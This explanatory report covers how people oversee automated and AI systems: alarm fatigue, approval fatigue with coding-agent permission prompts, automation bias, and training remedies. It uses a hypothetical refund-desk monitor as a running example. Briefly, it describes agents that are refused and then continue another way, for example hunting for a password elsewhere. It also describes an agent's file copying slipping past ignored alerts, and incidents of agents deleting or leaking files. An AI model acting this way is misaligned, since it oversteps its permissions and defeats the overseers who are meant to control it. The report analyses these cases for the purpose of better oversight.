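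Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. It also didn't test whether doctors could tell when an AI had done the task badly, which depends only partly on how well they do it themselves.

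Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to follow and authorise as they happen. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. These points give a reason to expect slower adaptation, but don't show that people won't adapt. The feedback loop is also a hypothesis, which they label "potential". They don't cite any study that followed people overseeing AI agents for months and tested whether those people became worse at finding the agents' mistakes.

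## When alerts are often wrong: false alarms and alarm fatigue

The refund monitor raises about 300 alerts a day, and about 220 of them are false alarms. If the alerts come in random order, an operator who opens 96 of them each day will see ten or more false alarms in a row about once a day. The alert after such a run is as likely to be correct as any other, but the operator might understandably be slow to open it.

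Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, the subject of Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. Later experimenters found that people who get many false alarms respond more slowly or ignore some alarms. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people mostly responded at once if 39% or more of the alarms were true, but slowly if only 25% were. The refund monitor's precision, 27%, is close to the lower figure.

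### Responding to only some alarms

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, a pattern called probability matching. When a quarter of the alarms were true, for example, they answered about a quarter of them. The other 10% tended to answer all of the alarms or none. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, a dissertation on the same students, Bliss (1993) reports that the alarm's urgency and the difficulty of the main task also changed response rates, but only modestly.

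Matching is a poor policy for someone who can't tell true alerts from false ones. Suppose the refund operator picks which alerts to open at random. As before, opening a false alarm costs £2 and missing a wrongful refusal costs £40.

| Operator's policy | Wrongful refusals found | Alerts handled correctly | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open all 300 alerts | 80 | 80 | £440 |
| Open 80 at random (matching) | 21 | 183 | £2,464 |
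| Open none | 0 | 220 | £3,200 |

Matching handles fewer alerts correctly than ignoring them all, and its expected loss is more than five times that of opening them all. When alerts all look alike, opening one more always changes the expected loss by the same amount, so the operator should open every alert if doing so lowers the loss and none if it raises it.

Opening only some alerts makes sense if the operator can tell at a glance which are more likely to be real. It may also be unavoidable when the operator doesn't have time to open them all. An operator with time for only 96 of the 300 alerts has a response rate of 32%, and a manager reading the records could easily mistake this staffing shortage for probability matching.

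Averages can also hide differences between individuals. Manzey and colleagues had 56 students run a simulated control room at a chemical plant. The students did sums to order chemicals. Meanwhile, a red or green light marked each container of product as faulty or sound, and the students could not check whether the light was right. The red light was right 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, depending on the student's group.

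In the groups whose red lights were right half the time or less, the average response rates looked like matching because they combined people with very different policies. Of the 35 students in those groups, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 responded to some alarms, and three responded to almost all.

The students who ignored nearly every alarm were mostly following a good strategy. The experiment took away two points for either ignoring a true alarm or responding to a false one, so ignoring alarms was the best policy when fewer than half were true. It also left more time for the sums. At the refund desk the same policy would be expensive, because a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. But if the shop judges its operators only by how many cases they close, they have much the same incentive to ignore alarms as the students did.

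Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring operators to respond to every alarm when they can't check whether an alarm is real and missing a real danger would be far worse than responding to a false alarm. Airline pilots already follow such a rule for the system that warns of an imminent collision with another aircraft.

### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer argued in 2001 and 2004 that people should judge an alert system's alerts and its silence separately. Compliance with alerts should depend on how often the alerts are right (27% of the time at the refund desk), and reliance on silence should depend on how often the silence is right (99.8% of the time there). On this view, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance.

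Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. The students used a joystick to follow a drifting target while also watching a gauge that the researchers had made hard to read. Half of the 80 trials contained a fault. One group had no alert and another had a spoken alert that was always right. For the remaining students, the alert was right in 60% of trials, but the errors differed:

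| Alert | Faults caught, out of 40 | False alarms, in 40 trials without a fault | Time to respond to a fault after a correct alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 0.37 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 1.69 seconds |

Students with no alert took 0.91 seconds on comparable trials, so the alert with many false alarms slowed people down even when it was right. Those using it still accepted 93% of its correct alerts, apparently after checking the gauge. Misses did not slow responses to alerts, which is what Meyer's view would predict.

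But the false alarms also reduced students' reliance on the alert when it was quiet. The alert never missed a fault, so students could safely have ignored the gauge during quiet periods. Their joystick control during those periods was clearly worse than that of students with the perfect alert, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge anyway.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm immediately, but may not notice a miss until much later, if ever. Obvious errors could make people distrust the whole system. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) examined this explanation in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*. In their study, 68 people monitored simulated drones with help from a collision-avoidance aid whose false alarms and misses were equally noticeable. Both kinds of error lowered trust by a similar amount, but people complied more with an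 aid prone to misses and relied more on an aid prone to false alarms.

This fits Meyer's view and suggests that false alarms do extra damage partly because they are easier to notice, but it doesn't show that they don't harm reliance. False alarms will be easier to notice than misses at the refund desk, where the operator closes false alarms all day but may not hear about a miss until weeks later. The earlier experiment is therefore probably the better guide there, although it had only about eight people in each group.

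Other studies disagree about how independent compliance and reliance are. Manzey's group saw no clear sign in four experiments that false alarms reduced reliance, perhaps because their green light gave people an explicit all-clear. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler tested for independence in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, and Manzey's group counts their results as evidence against it. Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots did better with extra false alarms than with extra misses.

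Distrust can also spread from one alert to another. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people watched two gauges, each with its own automated aid. One aid was more reliable, but people seemed to form a single impression of both. If the refund shop sends its unreliable alerts about delivery times to the same screen as its alerts about deleted claims, operators may treat both as unimportant.

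### When an alert is worse than none

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon pooled 35 comparisons from 16 studies of people working with and without imperfect automated aids. They estimated that an aid less than about 70% reliable was more likely to hurt people's performance than to help it. The 95% confidence interval for that threshold was 63% to 77%.

In *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis with stricter rules for including studies. They measured the size of each effect, whereas Wickens and Dixon had mainly scored whether the aid made people significantly better or worse. They put the cut-off at 65%, but with a much wider interval of 39% to 72%.

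That cut-off rests on very little evidence. Only two of the 12 studies in the new analysis found that an aid made people worse at anything. The same research group ran both, using similar tasks, and one was the joystick experiment. Without those two, Rein's group could not have calculated a cut-off.

Even a firm figure of 70% would be hard to apply to rare harms, because reliability here includes every case in which a monitor correctly raises no alert. The refund monitor scores 97.6% with those cases included. Without them, it is right in 80 of the remaining 320 cases, or 25%. Whether it passes the 70% test therefore depends on whether the shop counts the correct non-alerts.

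Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. It exceeded their cut-off when they counted every time it was correctly silent, and fell short when they counted none. They also looked for a precision cut-off, which would be more useful to someone setting up an AI monitor, but found no reliable relationship between precision and whether an aid helped. Better reliability doesn't always make people heed warnings. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, participants ignored warning sounds at both the high and the low reliability that the researchers tested.

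### Checking an alert before responding

The students in the chemical plant experiment could only accept a red light or ignore it. Manzey's group then repeated the experiment with 80 new students, who could open an image of the container to check whether the light was correct. The check always gave the right answer, but it took about eight seconds, during which the students couldn't do their sums.

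This almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, students checked most of them, and nobody ignored more than 90%. Students made the best decisions with this alarm, the least precise one, because they didn't trust it. They were right on 98% of its alarms. When 70% of alarms were true, students more often accepted them without checking, and were right on only 82%.

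This checking took time away from the students' other work. In the groups where at most half the alarms were true, students ordered about 19% fewer chemicals than those in the first experiment. The researchers call the checking excessive, and it may have been under the experiment's scoring. It would be easier to justify at a refund desk, where missing a real problem does far more harm.

In a third experiment, the researchers nearly doubled the length of a check, to about 14 seconds, and students still checked most alarms. Adding a third task in the last experiment had a bigger effect. Students whose alarms were right 10% of the time ignored most of them, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. Most students whose alarms were right 30% of the time still checked them.

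These experiments suggest that the amount of other work matters more than a few extra seconds per check, but they can't show what happens when a check takes 20 minutes. The students' check always gave the right answer, whereas a refund operator who looks again at the same "delivered" record can still be wrong.

### Hospitals and security teams

Hospital staff may have the worst false-alarm problem of any profession. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026), a paper about cyber defence, collects figures from earlier medical studies. Between 85% and 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid, and intensive care nurses faced as many as 350 alarms per bed per day, or about one every four minutes. The paper cites a 2015 study by Bonafide and colleagues as evidence that frequent false alarms make staff measurably slower to respond to real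 events.

The slowdown may be small for the most urgent alarms. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 alarms at three Swedish emergency departments. Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm within 11 seconds and a low-severity one within 132 seconds. The researchers estimated that an extra 100 alarms an hour would delay confirmation by less than one second for high-severity alarms and about 21 seconds for low-severity ones.

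Staff seem to have kept up with the urgent alarms by letting the others wait, which is what severity levels are for. However, the study compared busy and quiet hours and did not isolate the effect of false alarms. Confirming an alarm quickly also doesn't show that staff helped the patient, since a nurse could silence it in 11 seconds without looking at the patient.

*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on sensors that patients wear, reports that 30 of 48 studies on alerting found mainly negative effects, 14 found positive effects and four found mixed effects. Some hospital staff deliberately disabled or avoided alarms because they found the alarm fatigue unsustainable.

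"Alarm fatigue" can refer to two different problems, which Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, a study of drug alerts and reminders in patients' electronic records. One is overload, where a clinician has too much work, or work that is too complex, to pick out the useful alerts. The other is desensitisation, where a clinician stops reacting to an alert after seeing it many times. More staff should help with overload, but they won't fix desensitisation. At the refund desk, merging repeated alerts about the same delivery firm could help with both problems.

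Security analysts, who watch company networks for attacks, also leave many alerts unread. Conklin's group cites a 2023 report by Vectra AI in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and said that 83% were false. If the unread alerts were false at the same rate, about 500 of them a day would have been correct. Vectra sells software for detecting attacks, so it has an interest in making the problem look large.

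According to Conklin's group, Alahmadi and colleagues (2022) found that security analysts learn to ignore whole classes of alerts that harmless local activity explains. Suppose a company's backup program copies thousands of files every night at 2 a.m. and sets off the alert for data theft. An analyst who has investigated this alert 30 times has good reason to stop. But if an AI agent starts copying customer files at the same hour, it will set off the same alert, and the analyst will probably ignore that too.

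### Why air traffic controllers cope better

Air traffic controllers also get many false alerts, but a large field study found no cry-wolf effect among them. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) studied radar records around 495 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close together. Of these alerts, 45% were false, with individual centres ranging from 28% to 58%.

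Centres with more false alerts also had more alerts that controllers did not act on, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or responded to them late. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), reports that centres with more false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft coming too close to each other.

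A low response rate is weak evidence of alarm fatigue. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief. Judging whether that was a problem requires knowing how many of the ignored alerts were true.

The controllers' main advantage is probably that they are already watching both aircraft on the radar screen, so they can judge an alert in moments and may have seen the conflict coming. The field study offers some support for this, because controllers complied less with alerts and relied more on the absence of alerts when a conflict was harder to visualise.

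Many of their unnecessary alerts are also easy to understand. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) distinguishes unjustified false alarms from nuisance alerts, which are correct under the system's rules but continue because the software hasn't recognised what the controller has already done. For example, an alert might sound a few seconds after a controller has told one aircraft to turn. The alert is useless, but the controller knows why it sounded and has no reason to think the system is broken.

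Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings for aircraft en route between airports were nuisance alerts. The estimates were based partly on how often and when air traffic controllers responded, so they can't by themselves show that controllers were right to ignore these alerts.

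The result is also limited evidence about other jobs. More than half of the alerts in the 2009 study were true, a far higher share than for most hospital alarms. 495 alerts are also too few to rule out a rare lapse. Wickens's group notes that investigators have partly attributed some aircraft collisions to the cry-wolf effect.

### Alerts about AI agents

There is little direct field data on people who receive alerts about AI agents. Conklin and colleagues consider a related case, a submarine sailor who must review an AI system's reasoning about possible cyberattacks. The same screen shows notices about outdated printer firmware, and some alerts never clear because they come from the way the system was installed. They propose software that holds back minor alerts when the crew is busy. Their central claim is that conditions on board predict how well people review, but they describe this as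 a hypothesis that still needs testing.

The air traffic result probably applies best to people who work closely with an agent. A programmer who has followed a coding agent's changes all morning may know at once why an alert sounded. The refund operator hasn't seen any of the agent's 10,000 decisions before an alert arrives, so they have to reconstruct the case from records. That is harder than glancing at a radar screen and makes a cry-wolf effect more likely.

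Alerts about AI agents may also be much less precise than the alarms in these experiments. The students in the chemical-plant experiment ignored most alarms at 10% precision when they had a lot of other work. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, Anthropic's two-stage filter would have only 2% precision. Nobody should expect an operator with other work to check 49 false alarms for each correct one, particularly if each check takes several minutes.

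Some alerts about agents are also hard to understand, like those from OpenAI that give little more than a category as the reason. If such an alert turns out to be false, the operator can't easily tell whether the error was reasonable or the monitor is unreliable.

The students also had much better feedback than most operators will get. During practice, a buzzer told them when they had made a wrong decision, and the researchers then showed them exactly how reliable the alarm was. A refund operator who closes a correct alert as false gets no such feedback, and the shop's log records one more false alarm. If the operator wrongly closes half of the 80 correct alerts, the log will show a precision of 13% when the true figure is 27%. A manager who reads that log might raise the monitor's threshold, and the shop would then miss even more wrongful refusals.

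## When people must approve or correct what an AI does

Some companies have an agent get a person's approval before it acts, so that the person can stop a harmful action. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally requested approval before running a command or changing a file. The refund shop could likewise have its agent send an approval request for every claim.

An approval request is in effect an alert with its threshold set at zero. It comes before every action, harmful or harmless, so it misses no harm, but its precision is only the base rate of harmful actions. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, 9,999 of every 10,000 requests are false alarms, and the operator can't tell which kind a request is from its arrival alone.

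An approval request also stops the agent's work until the programmer answers it, whereas an ordinary alert can be left for later. Clicking "approve" is the quickest way to get the agent working again, and because harmful actions are so rare, approving without reading nearly always gives the same result as reading carefully. People then stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

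Reading carefully would also be expensive. If reviewers spent ten seconds on each of the day's 10,000 claims, the refund shop would need three or four of them working full-time, and ten seconds is only long enough to read the agent's explanation.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how often people catch a dangerous request. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring, and they worked in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

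The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated filter blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the filter blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the filter allowed. The other two numbers in this table follow from those totals.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter blocked** | 137 | 800 |
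| **Filter allowed** | 6 | 110 |

Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the filter blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that got past the filter seem to have been harder for people to catch too. If the testers and the filter had both reviewed every command, together they would have stopped 943, just six more than the filter stopped alone.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so this compares different people. Unless the vendor chose the timing at random, some of the decline could have come from testers who approved prompts quickly and so were more likely to reach 50. But even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue from that session can't be the main reason they failed.

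There are good reasons to distrust the exact figure. Anthropic sells the product that contains the filter, and it published the result in an announcement that the filter would become the default. The testers also weren't working on their own code. They could reasonably assume that no command would do much harm in an environment built for a study, whereas most developers would look harder at a command that deleted their own project.

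A single planted command is also a rare target, and people miss rare targets more often. But rarity probably explains only part of the result. In the visual search experiment described earlier, volunteers missed 30% of targets that appeared in one image in a hundred, while these testers missed 86%. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which would normally make people more careful.

Anthropic's report of the experiment doesn't include how often the testers refused harmless commands, so it can't show how well they told harmful commands from harmless ones.

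Routine prompts would be a weak safeguard even if the 13.6% figure were far too low. If developers working on their own projects caught dangerous commands four times as often as the testers did, they would still approve nearly half of them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This can be good advice, because someone who reviews one important change a week can give it more attention than someone clicking through their fiftieth prompt of the afternoon.

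### When people know what to look for

People can do much better than the testers did. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports results from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Across 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about a third of the threats, but players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases a whole disk.

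About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew their task was to spot them. The game also attracted attention on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, so many players may have known the commands well. Players caught some of the threats because they blocked too many commands in general. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

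A third test used people who don't work in software. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had participants supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these oversteps.

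| Test | Requests that people should have refused | Did people know what to look for? | Share they refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | No | 13.6% |
| Yan's participants | 7 of 18 | Partly, from the day's goals | 59.6% |
| Wauters's players | About a third | Yes | About 66% of all threats; 88% of obviously destructive commands |

These tests differ in too many ways to show how much each difference mattered. But they make ignorance an unlikely explanation for the 13.6%, since most programmers can recognise a clearly dangerous command when they are looking for one.

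Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including any money, data or recipient involved, and people did respond to the consequences. Only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling, but 88% approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. The user had requested neither action, but some people may have been happy for the assistant to make the call, so this is a weaker test of oversight than a command that erases a disk.

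### What approval rates show about reading

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March 2026. The increase could reflect better behaviour by the agents, less careful users, or a change in who was still using prompts.

An approval rate of 97% isn't very good evidence that nobody reads the prompts. If one action in 10,000 were harmful and users refused only harmful actions, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.99% of requests. Users who approve only 97% must therefore be refusing some harmless actions, perhaps because they want the agent to do the job another way.

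The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They could hardly reject so many without forming a view of at least some of them. But a plan also gives people more to disagree with, because it describes a whole approach in ordinary language, and it is easy to change because the work hasn't started. Even a careful reader would find nothing to object to in a command to list the files in a folder. So users could read every command as closely as every plan and still reject far fewer commands. The lower rejection rate for commands is consistent with people approving permission prompts without checking them, but only a test with a known right answer, like the planted command, can show that they do.

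By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without a permission prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. These settings are better evidence of impatience than the approval rate, because users can't read prompts they have switched off.

### Fatigue, deadlines and hidden consequences

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). Because these answers are self-reported, the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

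A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". This is ordinary fatigue, and fewer requests should help.

Deadlines can also keep people from reading what they approve. Another interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and shipping it unread once it passed a test. Someone in that position may not read even the first request of the day, so cutting the number of prompts would help little unless the manager also allowed time to read the rest.

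Salerno and colleagues warn software makers not to treat repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference. A programmer who keeps approving file deletions may just be in a hurry, and a tool that learns from those clicks could wrongly conclude that deleting files is fine.

Even someone who reads every word can approve a harmful action if the approval prompt doesn't show what the action will do. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of AI agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or being open to such misuse. They judged that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action.

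For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the file contains. A request to build a program can look just as routine even when one of the program's components contains hidden code that steals the user's login keys. Some loss was permanent in 40% of the cases where the reports showed whether the user could recover from the harm.

Nobody files a public report when a prompt works, so these counts can't show how often prompts fail or why the 80 users turned them off. Zhong's group attributes the users' choice to fatigue, which is plausible, but deadline pressure would also lead users to turn prompts off.

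Many of the 31 would not count as showing automation bias under Jovchevski's narrow definition, because they couldn't reasonably have known better. Neither would a refund operator who approved a request that read only "Refuse claim? Carrier status: delivered".

Refusing a request doesn't always stop the action. One of Salerno's interviewees turned down several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits those refusals were meant to set. For example, an agent denied access to a password file might look for the password elsewhere, even though the user meant that it shouldn't use the password at all.

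### Fewer prompts, less protection

Standing rules might reduce fatigue. Yan had another 35 participants set rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. For each, they could tell the assistant to go ahead, ask first, or never do it.

Participants who set rules in advance chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, but blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for people who reviewed each action individually. Most of the unrequested actions that went ahead did so because a participant approved them when prompted.

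This result counts against the idea that fewer prompts automatically make people more careful. Perhaps participants felt that writing a rule had already dealt with the risk, though the study didn't test that. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment can't show what rules would do for a programmer who gets hundreds. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less reliable.

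### Correcting an AI's judgement

Outside coding, people more often have to correct an AI's answer than approve its next action. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this kind of correction with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers already marked right or wrong and a grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. The fair grade was 8 for teachers who saw four right answers and 2 for those who saw one. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had.

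The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged was 3 points off.

| | Grade from a colleague | Grade from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unfairly harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.38 points off | 1.58 points off |
| Unfairly lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.93 points off | 1.81 points off |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected less of the error if they thought the grade came from an AI. The difference was 0.20 points, or about 14%, before adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds and regions, and 0.30 points, or 22%, after. When the grade was too lenient, labeling it as an AI's made no clear difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of 0.30 points.

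These were commission errors of the strong kind, because the teachers had the evidence in front of them. But the AI label explains only a small part of the errors. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh grade were still off by 1.38 points on average, so much of the problem was deference to any existing grade.

In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou attributes the effect to people taking strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's whether or not the grade was harsh, though the gap was smaller when it was. They also gave these ratings after grading, so they may have been justifying what they had just done. Teachers who were younger, more educated or more confident with technology seemed to defer most, but the differences between groups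 are uncertain.

If operators do trust an AI more when it is strict, those at the refund desk might let a wrongful refusal stand more readily than a payment that looks too generous, even though the refusal is what hurts the customer.

Feedback may not fix such errors. DHInsights reports two experiments in which an AI wrongly classified fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment. The physicians could see how patients responded, but kept to the AI's classification. In one experiment, they didn't notice that the treatment had no effect.

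In the pathology experiment from the first section, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026, *Stuck on Suggestions*) counted an estimate as wrong only if it fell on the wrong side of 25% tumour cells, the level needed for a particular genetic test. The 7% rate of automation bias therefore misses a subtler influence, because it leaves out every case where the AI moved an expert's estimate in the wrong direction but not across that threshold.

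The researchers measured the AI's influence by modelling each final estimate as a weighted mix of the expert's earlier unaided estimate and the AI's. The expert's own estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44, so an expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would typically finish near 30%. The AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 when experts had only ten seconds to decide. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

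Moving about halfway towards a second opinion is sensible if that opinion is as good as one's own, and the AI did reduce the experts' average error. Worryingly, they also moved towards the AI's opinion when it was badly wrong, though not as far. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 harmful changes may have been ordinary inconsistency on a difficult task.

### Cadets and civilians

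Training might make people better at resisting bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then got a recommendation that they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

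In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, including trials where the AI was right. Using a model, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets had about an 8% chance of following it and the public about 18%.

Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how reliable the advice was. Cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when testing was still under way, while the public made almost no distinction between the two.

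The study can't establish that the cadets' training caused the difference. Cadets were already much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%, which is close to guessing. People who can identify an aircraft have less reason to listen to bad advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but other differences between the groups could still matter, and the public took the survey three years earlier, in 2022.

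### Rejecting good advice

People can also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, by rejecting an automated system's advice when following it would have been better. By the West Point researchers' measure, this happened in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public, far more often than automation bias.

Those figures probably exaggerate how often cadets rejected correct advice. The number of trials is about what the experiment would produce if the count included trials where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If it did, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would be counted as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues also warn that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

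*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from medicine. Giving professional radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments, though both can draw on the same information, as when a refund operator and the agent read the same delivery record.

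Too much trust in machines doesn't easily explain the behavior of both Anthropic's testers and the radiologists and pathologists. Rosbach and colleagues found their experts reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the advice was right. One possible explanation is that the pathologists and the cadets had already reached their own answers before they saw the AI's. The testers and the Greek teachers started from something already on the screen, and changing it took effort. No experiment here varied when people saw the AI's answer while keeping the task the same, so this explanation is a guess.

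When a system is usually right, an operator who rejects even a small share of its good decisions can add more mistakes than they fix. The refund agent decides 9,900 claims properly each day and gets 100 wrong. Suppose an operator corrected all 100 mistakes but also overturned 5% of the proper decisions. The shop would then make 495 mistakes a day instead of 100. To reduce the total number of mistakes, this operator would have to overturn fewer than about one in 99 proper decisions. An operator who caught only 13.6% of the mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did, would have to overturn fewer than about one in 700.

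## Design, training and testing that keep operators attentive

Warning operators that the automation can be wrong is the simplest remedy for automation bias, but it does little on its own. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes the experiment in which students watched simulated cockpit gauges with an automated aid. The aid gave each student six wrong instructions that the other instruments contradicted. Although the researchers had warned them that the aid could be wrong, the students followed 3.9 of the six on average, and almost a quarter followed all six.

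They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. People can follow an aid's instructions even when they underrate its reliability.

### Letting trainees see the automation fail

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared warning people that an aid might fail with also letting them experience its failures. In the study, 24 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised an alarm and diagnosed the fault when something broke. All the students were told that the aid might fail, and for half of them it missed two of ten faults during training.

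In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail. Each group had only about a dozen people, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Three faults later the aid missed another one, and the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% failed to notice). The warned students had apparently learned from the first miss what the others had learned in training. The advantage of training is that this first miss happens in a simulation, where it can't hurt a customer.

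Seeing the aid miss faults taught people to check when it reported no fault, but not to check its diagnoses. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with no real difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which wrong diagnoses during training made people check diagnoses more carefully, but did not make them check more when the aid reported no fault.

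Trainees need to see each kind of failure. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested 88 students with an aid that gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Of the 44 students who had never seen it give a wrong diagnosis, nine followed the advice, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one at the start. The latter group's trust in the aid slowly recovered as it kept working, but they went on checking nearly everything. The longest sessions lasted about two hours, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last a month.

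At the refund desk, a training session could include a fault that the monitor misses, a false alarm, and a wrongful refusal with a persuasive explanation. The main drawback is the time that extra checking takes. In the 2008 experiment, students who had seen the aid fail looked up about a third more information during quiet periods, and a real operator would have to take that time from other work. Training also can't include failures that nobody has thought of, such as an agent that counts delivery to a depot as delivery to a doorstep.

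Skitka's report also describes a test of a second crew member, special training and prompts to verify. In the results her group published in 2000, two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A company therefore can't assume that adding a second reviewer will halve the number of misses.

### Accountability for accuracy

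People might check more if they expect to have to justify their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with students in 2000. Students held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors.

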